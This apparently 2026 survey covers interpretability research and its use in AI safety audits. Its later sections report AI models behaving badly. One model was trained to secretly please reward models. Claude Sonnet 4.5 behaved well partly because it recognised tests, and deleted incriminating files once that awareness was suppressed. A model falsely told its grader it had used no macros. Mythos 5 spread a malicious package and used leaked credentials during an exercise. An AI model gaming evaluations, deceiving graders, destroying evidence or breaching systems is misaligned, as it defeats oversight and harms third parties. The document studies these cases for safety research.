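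The review reports that other groups had reproduced many of the findings. Gemma 2 2B, a weak model by the standards of the time, went from Dallas to Texas to Austin as well, and also had a direct shortcut. Because the models were small, the results were often less interesting than Anthropic's results on Haiku, and some were odd. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and found a feature that favours even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. The reviewers could not always tell whether such heuristics belonged to the model or to the transcoder.

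Some researchers have evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them by something like rotation, but attribution graphs of the same sums show a collection of lookup tables. The reviewers think transcoders may "shatter" such shapes, because their training rewards keeping the information in an activation but not its geometry. Sparse autoencoders similarly cut the circle of weekdays into pieces. The reviewers call the graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but finding a general method for adding any two numbers requires studying many prompts together.

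Work in 2026 has done more to extend the method's reach than to remove these limits. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, whose cost has been an obstacle for smaller groups. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies graphs to a version of Gemma 3 that handles images as well as text, though human experts still derive the final circuit from each graph. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the open library to trace how a model forms the signals read by linear probes, the simpler method that had beaten sparse autoencoders at detection. Anthropic reported in May that a feature's connections to later features predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour.

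Others have tried to work without the replacement model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces attention in a single run of the original model. On the Alice-and-Bob task, the same components took part in every language tested, but the signals between them differed, and differed more between less similar languages. This is slightly at odds with the shared concepts found in Haiku. Both findings could be right, since the tasks and models differ and Haiku's shared features were mostly in its middle layers.

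### How much of the circuit claim stands

The California swap and the changes to rhymes and withheld answers all pass the test that Olah and colleagues set in *Zoom In*, which is to predict the effect of an edit. But the edits are crude, often changing whole groups of features at several times their natural strength, and the predictions concern which way the answer will move.

Finer predictions are less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues compared how the patched replacement model and the real one respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences then grew with every layer, and larger transcoders were, if anything, slightly worse. Across pairs of features, the influence computed from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature, so a graph is useful for deciding what to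 test next, but its predictions still need testing. Part of the mismatch probably comes from the transcoder's design. In the Copenhagen example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other over successive layers, and a cross-layer graph leaves that out even if the real model does it too.

Features form circuits that explain some of a commercial model's behaviour. In 2020 this was speculation based on vision networks. There is little support for the stronger claim that statements about the whole model reduce to statements about circuits. Attribution graphs succeeded on about a quarter of the prompts tried, which were short, mostly simple questions that the researchers chose themselves. Lindsey and colleagues regard cross-layer transcoders as a stepping stone and thought it quite likely that they would later publish significantly different methods.

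A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, wanted to see the method tried on hard auditing games. Anthropic's researchers wrote that the method could catch a problem by luck, but that there was a "very significant likelihood" of missing the computation that mattered, so a search that found nothing would be only weak evidence of safety. For example, if an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides something dangerous, and that graphs would reveal it one time in four, a search that finds nothing lowers the 10% only to 7.7%.

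## Can models be fully understood without sparse autoencoders?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders explain a model through a second network that imitates part of it but always leaves something out. Some researchers who still hope for a full explanation have tried to avoid using a second network. OpenAI trained small language models that are readable from the start. At Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, one group splits a trained model's weights into parts, and another has gone back to reading individual neurons. Neither company has yet fully explained a language model that people use.

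### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron can read from and write to every number in the residual stream, so a concept can spread over many places. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 autoencoder, tried to prevent this by removing connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and zeroed the rest, gradually tightening the limit until only about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models.

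They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. In one, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest group of neurons and similar units that could do the task while every other unit was frozen at its average value. The group had to reach a loss of 0.15, which is about an 86% probability on the right token. The circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the units in a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on that task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

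The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. Early in the model, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

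A second circuit decides whether a list in Python should close with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15 (the numbers are invented). Two opening brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, which is above the threshold. In a list of 40 tokens they average only 0.05, so the model should wrongly close the list with one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the full model made this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than most of the edits researchers have made with attribution graphs, because the explanation predicted an error on inputs unlike those it came from.

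The researchers chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, yet each took about a day's work. They also doubted that anyone could have found all three from the weights alone. The main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so someone could plausibly trace it without knowing the task. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and smaller parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, but the same is not true of Pythia-70M, an ordinary model used as a control.

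This method takes too much compute to use on frontier models. A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They expect that such models will probably never reach the frontier, and propose building a series of them up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. They hope the same kinds of circuit recur in larger models, as Olah and colleagues had proposed in *Zoom In*.

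They also tried to explain an existing model by training a sparse model alongside it, with small "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary four-layer model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. They point out that each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. Anyone who used bridges to explain a frontier model would therefore have to worry about reconstruction error again.

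Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would be a more basic problem. If so, no amount of compute would let developers build a readable model that does those tasks well.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from a finished model and takes apart its weights instead of its activations. A table of weights can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which measures how far the activation points in one direction and writes that amount in another. Take a table that turns an activation (x, y) into (2x + y, y). One way to split it uses these two pieces:

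- piece 1 reads x and writes it along (2, 0)
- piece 2 reads y and writes it along (1, 1)

On the activation (3, 0), piece 1 gives (6, 0) and piece 2 gives (0, 0), so deleting piece 2 doesn't change the answer. The same table can also be split into a piece that reads x + y and writes it along (1, 1), and a piece that reads x and writes it along (1, −1). On the same activation, these give (3, 3) and (3, −3), which also add up to (6, 0), but deleting either piece changes the answer. The method favors the first split because it needs fewer pieces for each input. As with superposition, there can be more pieces than the table has rows or columns.

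The researchers' first version of the method took too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings to use on real models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more robust, but still worked mostly with toy networks. The newer method checked whether pieces were really unneeded by deleting random amounts of them, which can miss a problem. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded pieces each shift the output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. Deleting each with a probability of one half typically moves the output by about 0.5, because most of the shifts cancel, whereas an adversary who deletes only the pieces that push upwards moves it by 5.

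*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026) added an adversary to training. This algorithm looks for the combination of deletions that does the most damage, and the decomposition has to hold up under those deletions. The paper covers a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, the largest that anyone had fully decomposed in this way. It is about the size of Pythia-70M, on which Cunningham and colleagues had used sparse autoencoders in 2023. A model with a trillion weights is about 15,000 times larger.

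In this small model, the method rebuilt the model's output more accurately than transcoders did for a given number of active pieces. Its pieces were about as easy to interpret and split less into narrow variants. The deletion test should reduce this splitting. If the method broke a general mechanism into near-copies for special cases, the copies would read almost the same direction, so all of them would act on any input that needed one. Deleting the supposedly idle copies would then change the answer.

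The method also applies to attention, which attribution graphs hold fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces that work across several attention heads, including a pair that detects "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". They then edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts words for emotions, with the result they expected. An explanation in terms of the weights makes such edits easier to plan, whereas a transcoder shows only how a substitute for the weights behaves.

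These results make parameter decomposition the best answer so far to the objection that autoencoder features may not be features the model itself uses. The pieces add up to the model's weights, apart from a remainder that training keeps small, and they have to work under tests designed to make them fail. Bushnaq and colleagues describe pieces that pass as strong candidates for the model's true mechanisms, if one accepts that real networks have such mechanisms. It is unknown whether the method can be made to use little enough compute for a commercial model.

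### Back to the neurons

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued that most of this effort was unnecessary. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2. He had helped convince the field that neurons were hopeless, but he now thinks that he and the others misread their evidence.

Some of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1. *Zoom In* had shown a car detector apparently spreading its signal over several dog neurons, and the team took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a form later neurons could recover. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found no later neuron that uses the combined signal. He also retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's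 last layer, but he found 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret in the new version, which was the same size and trained on the same images.

He then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated features in the same neuron when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have done this most. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. For example, a small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version had several neurons for particular cars. This is a fair test of superposition in vision networks, although it relies largely on his own judgement of which neurons make sense.

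For language models, he offers a rough audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion weights. Its unit is the *neuron pole*, meaning one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's value. In the classic perceptron, a neuron is either at zero or positive. In most recent models, a neuron's value is the product of a gate, which is either near zero or positive, and a second number that can have either sign. A strongly positive neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, and a strongly negative one adds the opposite direction.

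| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | 2–4% |

Cammarata compares this with 2023, when the OpenAI project found 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The third of one percent that scored at least 0.8 is a stricter count from the same project. The 2023 and newer figures are not directly comparable because the models, the tools and the definition of success all differ. Counting poles separately also raises the newer figure, because a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. The change is too large for this counting method alone to explain, but nobody can say how much of it comes from better models and how much from a more lenient test.

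Cammarata argues that some neurons look polysemantic because training extends them step by step from a first meaning to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, but each step follows sensibly from the one before.

### What happens when most neurons are switched off

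On 10 November, Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), with Cammarata as a co-author. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers each contain many perceptrons, called experts, and use only some of them for each token. For every token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss were 2, this increase would lower the probability the model gives to the correct token by about 6%.

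Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and which later ones use its output, and grouped the cases by function. Most neurons had either one function or one that affected the model far more than the others. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, but claim that the firings that matter have a few functions, which a short description can cover.

Researchers outside Goodfire found something similar by looking at what neurons output instead of what activates them. In November, Shone and Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, described a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds both to questions about a password-cracking program and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026). In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", which is the first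 word of the program's name, John the Ripper, and the name of the evangelist. They estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Neurons have another advantage over dictionary features because their number is fixed. Llama 3.1 8B has exactly 458,752 of them, and two researchers who study the model will find the same ones. This removes the disagreement between training runs that Paulo and Belrose found in autoencoders. However, Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although those neurons mostly concern related things. A model that stores facts about more coffee shops than it has neurons must represent many of the shops as combinations of neurons, which a list of individual neurons does not include.

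### What the critics dispute

Cammarata's essay drew far more attention than most interpretability research, and specialists had mixed reactions to it. MIT Technology Review reported on the argument on 19 October. According to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University told the magazine that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, had written that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. He also thought it stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already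 Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right because they are shares of different things. Knowing that a neuron responds to the Titanic does not explain why the model gave a particular answer. That answer depends on thousands of neurons and on attention, and neither Goodfire study of neurons breaks attention down. Cammarata told the magazine that some people had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

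He also acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on which activations the auditor ignores as too weak. A neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on people connected with him, and the Titanic neuron on other voyages and steam engines, so an auditor who counted weaker activations would find more jobs per neuron. In the sets he had examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures if he considered only strong activations, but he calls these samples relatively small. Bricken and colleagues had scored the whole range of activity to avoid being misled by the strongest activations.

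Tigges and colleagues have a good reply, that weak activations can be ignored if the model hardly needs them. But their figure comes from one model and excludes its always-on expert. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured the share of neurons that each of 23 open models needs per token if its loss may rise by the same 2.9%. The share falls from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, which supports Goodfire's view that larger models are no messier. Yet 21.5% is almost three times Goodfire's 7.8%. Tigges and colleagues describe neurons mainly in the top and bottom 3% of their range, so in a model like Gemma 3 their descriptions would probably miss activations that matter. The number of neurons to read also matters, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

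Another objection is that a neuron's description only summarises what it did on a sample of text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, also on LessWrong, praises the Goodfire studies but recalls that Elhage and colleagues wanted to reverse-engineer transformers partly to anticipate behaviour that nobody had seen. If a model has a backdoor that the sample never triggers, the neurons involved will get harmless descriptions that are correct for the sample. Tigges and colleagues give an example of a rare function in an ordinary neuron, which is for Colorado but is occasionally used for tornadoes. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, but it still limits how much reassurance a list of harmless neuron descriptions can give.

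Goodfire benefits commercially if people believe models are easy to understand. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial stake is a reason to wait for more tests by outsiders. The first two, by Shone and Dunlap and by inneratom-ai, support some of Goodfire's claims and qualify others.

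### Agents that label and test

In the 2023 project, GPT-4 worked from only a few passages of text, but Goodfire now uses AI agents that can run experiments. An agent can guess what a neuron does, write new texts to test the guess, trace the neurons before and after it, and revise the description. Cammarata thinks the field should have been doing this kind of routine science on a very large scale all along.

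In the first of three tests by Tigges and colleagues, another model used only an agent's description of a neuron to tell text on which the neuron fires from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles text on which the neuron fires, and Heap and colleagues had shown that even features of untrained networks can score well on tests of this kind. In the second, harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values that an AI predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could have repaired. The second test resembles a strict one that Bricken and colleagues had proposed in 2023 and thought very expensive, but it covers only one neuron at a time. If predicted values replaced every neuron's activations at once, their errors could add up.

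In the third test, agents wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens did. This partly answers the objection about the sample, because the agents aren't limited to collected text. But an agent that writes text to fit a description will mostly confirm the function it already knows about. To find a backdoor, it would have to look for inputs that make a neuron behave in ways that don't fit the description.

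Agents remove one serious obstacle, the time people need to analyse circuits. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of their circuits, so a thousand circuits would take one person more than four years, whereas agents can work in parallel. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent helped choose neurons for detecting harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Gao and colleagues think automation has lacked simple enough units to work with. Sparse circuits, weight pieces or neurons might provide them.

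The agents' descriptions are only as reliable as the tests used to check them, and Olah's worry about having to trust an AI auditor has become more pressing. Tests like the 73% measurement reduce the need for trust because a person can check the score without believing the agent's account. These tests work best for neurons whose effects are easy to measure. There is no comparable score yet for an agent's explanation of why a large model chose one long answer over another.

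## What do interpretability methods contribute to the safety of frontier models now?

Nobody can yet explain a commercial language model in full, but developers already use partial explanations in their safety work. Anthropic has published most of the known cases, so much of the evidence comes from one company examining its own models.

### Four teams and a planted objective

The best-controlled case is a larger version of the auditing game that Olah's team played with vision networks. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built the model that later answered "chocolate" when Lindsey and colleagues asked it about soup. Marks's team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 odd preferences of reward models, such as chocolate in recipes, and rewarded it for acting on 47 of them. It also began to act on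 the other five and on new ones it read about in a prompt, so it had learned a general aim of pleasing its graders.

Four teams who knew nothing of this then looked for anything concerning about the model. Three of them had its weights and a sample of its training data, which contained about 450 of the invented documents among 4.5 million sequences of text. The fourth team came from outside Anthropic and could only prompt the model.

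| Team | Access | What led it to the invented documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | A feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Odd behaviours, then a similar feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | Searching the data for suspicious names and phrases | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts only | Never found them | over 70 |

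Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active. One of them fired most strongly on the invented documents, which were about reward-model biases.

The teams' solving times make sparse autoencoders look more useful than they were. The organisers had planned only one team with autoencoders, but they split it after one researcher solved the problem in 90 minutes, before most of the team in California was awake. Team 1 therefore consists of only the fastest person, and everyone else who had autoencoders took longer than the team without them.

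Marks and colleagues later found that a much simpler tool could have replaced the winning step. They used a small, separate language model to rank the training texts by how close their meaning was to Team 1's sentence, and an invented document came 20th. This search did not use the audited model, so the feature may have only matched one text about AI behaviour with another. Features did better than the search when the researchers started from examples of the bad behaviour, such as a recipe with needless chocolate, where the search usually failed. But by then the researchers knew what they were looking for, and it is unclear whether an auditor who didn't would have tried the same inputs.

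The exercise reached the lowest of the three grades of legibility, listing what a model represents. One item from an incomplete list pointed people to the right documents, and they worked out the objective by reading them. The planted objective was also unusually easy to find because the training data spelled it out. A real model might pick up a bad aim from thousands of examples that never mention it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released an open copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), so outsiders can now test other methods on it.

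### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

In September 2025 Anthropic used interpretability to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* calls this the first such audit of a frontier model that the company knew of. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence against itself, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11%. But Sonnet 4.5 also remarked in more than 80 of the scenarios that it seemed to be in a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained its low rates of deception.

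A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding every answer that mentioned a test could have missed some cases. Anthropic's researchers therefore looked at the model's activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a late version of the model and compared how active each feature was in an early version and in the final one. The features whose activity grew most on the scenarios included those for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text.

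They then suppressed 14 directions, one at a time, while the model worked through the scenarios. Ten were features. The other four came from a simpler method, subtracting the activation for one sentence, such as a statement that the scenario is real, from the activation for its opposite. Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, mostly in 1% to 5% of scenarios and at worst in 8% to 9%. Suppressing ten random features equally strongly never caused misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour doesn't come from just any disturbance.

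In one scenario, the model worked for a company and had a chance to delete files containing evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that it had refused partly because it recognized the test, even though it didn't say so.

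The 8% to 9% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use. The researchers tuned the strength of the suppression by hand to get the largest effect that still left the model coherent, and they could not rule out that it also impaired the model's reasoning. The scenarios closely resembled ones from the model's training, which may also have lowered the original figure. In other tests, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4, while misbehaviour stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic concluded that test awareness explained part of the model's improvement but not all of it.

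Of all the published cases, this one did most to change how people should read a safety result, because it showed that a score of 0% depended partly on the model recognising the test. Suppressing the features changed what the model did, so the work goes beyond listing them, but it doesn't trace how recognising a test leads to good behaviour. The autoencoder contributed by revealing what had changed during training, but a direction from the simpler method produced the file deletion.

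### Asking a second model what an activation means

A feature is a direction in a model's activations, and someone has to work out what it stands for. Several newer tools skip that step and translate activations directly into words. These tools are more valuable because, as Anthropic acknowledges, a model's written reasoning does not always include everything that shapes its answer.

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert an activation from the model under study into an early layer of the oracle and ask a question in plain English, such as what the model is hiding. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built on earlier work of this kind in *Activation Oracles*. According to the LessWrong post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, their training data had about a million examples. In about 600,000 of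 them, the oracle had to name words that came before or after the activation's position in a text. In another 300,000 it had to recover the instructions that the other model had received, and 60,000 were ordinary questions with known answers. One test used a model that gives hints about a secret word but never says it. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Activation Oracles*, the oracle could extract the word from the model's activations.

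The oracle may also answer without drawing on the other model's internal reasoning. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the published oracles often gave answers too vague to check, and confidently made up details when asked for them. In many apparent successes, the oracle was reconstructing the text around the activation and paraphrasing it, which it could do because it had learned mainly to predict nearby words. A capable language model can also guess a plausible answer from the question alone. *Building better activation oracles* describes an attempt to fix such problems that improved accuracy only marginally.

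### Squeezing an activation through a paragraph

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to avoid leading questions by asking none. Their tool consists of two models, each of which starts as a copy of the model under study. One receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. The other receives only the description and has to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

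|h − ĥ|²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. This is the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder, but here the information has to pass through fewer than 500 tokens of text instead of a few active features. After training, the rebuilt activations explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

The formula rewards any text from which the second model can rebuild the activation, even gibberish, and some early training runs ended in garbled text. The researchers prevented this by first teaching the first model to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalising it during training for writing too differently from how it had before. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The second model could rebuild the activations almost as well from the altered text, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of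 the words.

Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of that model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the tool's descriptions mentioned a Russian speaker well before anything the user wrote hinted at one. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found such examples in the data. The tool led the researchers to the cause, and the examples are evidence for it that doesn't depend on trusting the tool.

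In another case, the model received a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. Both methods traced the same answer, which puts the case on the second grade. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model wrote its answer. The researchers therefore thought the model had noticed the conflict rather than planned to deceive.

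The tool revealed a more worrying case during the audit of the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a line stating that it had used none. Nothing the model wrote explained why, but the tool's descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for cases where Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested but didn't say so. They described 50 random tokens from each of its answers and flagged the answer if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of answers on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never openly mentioned a test. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The method can also miss awareness. On a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer,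 the method flagged fewer answers than the number in which the model openly mentioned a test, partly because the 50 tokens seldom came from the passages that mentioned it.

The tool could also find the objective that Marks and colleagues had planted in a model. An AI agent that could talk to the model and read the descriptions identified it without access to the training data. Agents that used a sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did no better than those without one. But the model that writes the descriptions began as a copy of the audited model, so it may already have contained the hidden knowledge. The descriptions also depended on the layer. Those from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

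The main danger is that the descriptions contain false statements. They quote sentences that the text does not contain, or name a particular king when the text only concerns his dynasty. The researchers therefore trust broad themes more than details, and statements that recur over neighbouring tokens more than ones that appear once. These rules come from statements about the text, which anyone can check. Nobody knows whether they also hold for statements about what the model intends, and the language model that writes the descriptions could infer an intention that the activation does not contain. The computation required also limits the method's use. At 500 tokens of description for each token, describing a 10,000-token conversation would take 5 million tokens.

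### Words the model is ready to say

Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a cheaper tool, the *Jacobian lens*. It uses no second model. Researchers calculate how a small change to an activation at one layer would change the last layer's output, at the same token and at later ones. These sensitivities form a table of numbers called a Jacobian. They average the tables over a thousand texts to get one table J for each layer, and then compute

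scores = W × norm(J × h)

where h is the activation, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and W is the table that the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens describe the activation.

Averaging across texts separates what an activation generally makes the model ready to say from its effect in one text. In an invented example, a small change along one direction raises the score of "fake" by 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9 in three texts, and changes the score of "bridge" by 3, −1 and −2. "Bridge" has the largest single effect, but it averages zero while "fake" averages 0.9, so the lens links the direction with "fake".

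When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code with a bug or a web page with planted instructions, the lens picked up signs that the model had noticed the problem. In safety tests, the lens produced words such as "leverage", "panic" and "fictional". Removing the directions for words like "fictional" sometimes brought out bad behaviour, a result similar to the one in the system card. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in the model trained to please its graders, and "secretly" and "trick" in another model trained to write malicious code.

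The paper compares these words to a global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain makes a small part of its activity available for deliberate thought and speech. For safety, the lens's omissions matter more than this analogy. Most of the model's features lie outside this space, and the model can still write fluently when researchers suppress the space. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that fit into a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. It might miss a harmful process that runs automatically or that the model would never put into words. Anthropic also invited outside comments from Dehaene, Naccache and others, including Neel Nanda, who replicated some of the findings on an openly available model.

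In October 2026 Anthropic published a refinement called the J++ lens, by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey. The original lens averages over positions, some of which contribute mostly noise. J++ sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each, and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly means discarding the bad clusters. The new version also filters out spurious words. It found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, but a cleaner average doesn't capture what the model has no tendency to say.

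### What the investigations of real incidents added

In 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

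Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this to be the model's belief, but later said that it should not have made such a strong claim. Most of the evidence for this revision came from behavioural experiments. When researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and made it clearer that the internet was real, it still went ahead unless the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence without the preceding events were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

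The researchers also analysed the activations, which "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state. For an unreleased research model involved in another incident, activations weakly suggested that it had explained away evidence so that it could continue. This work was an attempt at the second grade, tracing why a model acted, on runs that lasted 10 to 34 hours. It supported a conclusion that the other experiments had largely established.

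Interpretability did not prevent the incidents either. Anthropic says that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it had never tested an exercise with such mixed signs of simulation and reality. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it would have concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real. Reading activations might help in such a case, but natural language autoencoders are too expensive to run over a whole record this long, and an investigator who knows which part to examine has already done much of the investigation.

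The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire during the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's models had caused security breaches. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside groups that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest, which matter because OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged in September. It's too early for the arrangement to show whether Goodfire's methods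 help.

### Has any audit shown that a harmful trait is absent?

No interpretability method has proved that a frontier model is free of deception. The Sonnet 4.5 audit came closest to trying. It found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had grown during training, but Anthropic wrote that the experiments were "far from airtight" and did not rule deception out. The behavioural result isn't proof either, because a model that misbehaved in 3% of such scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 of them without misbehaving.

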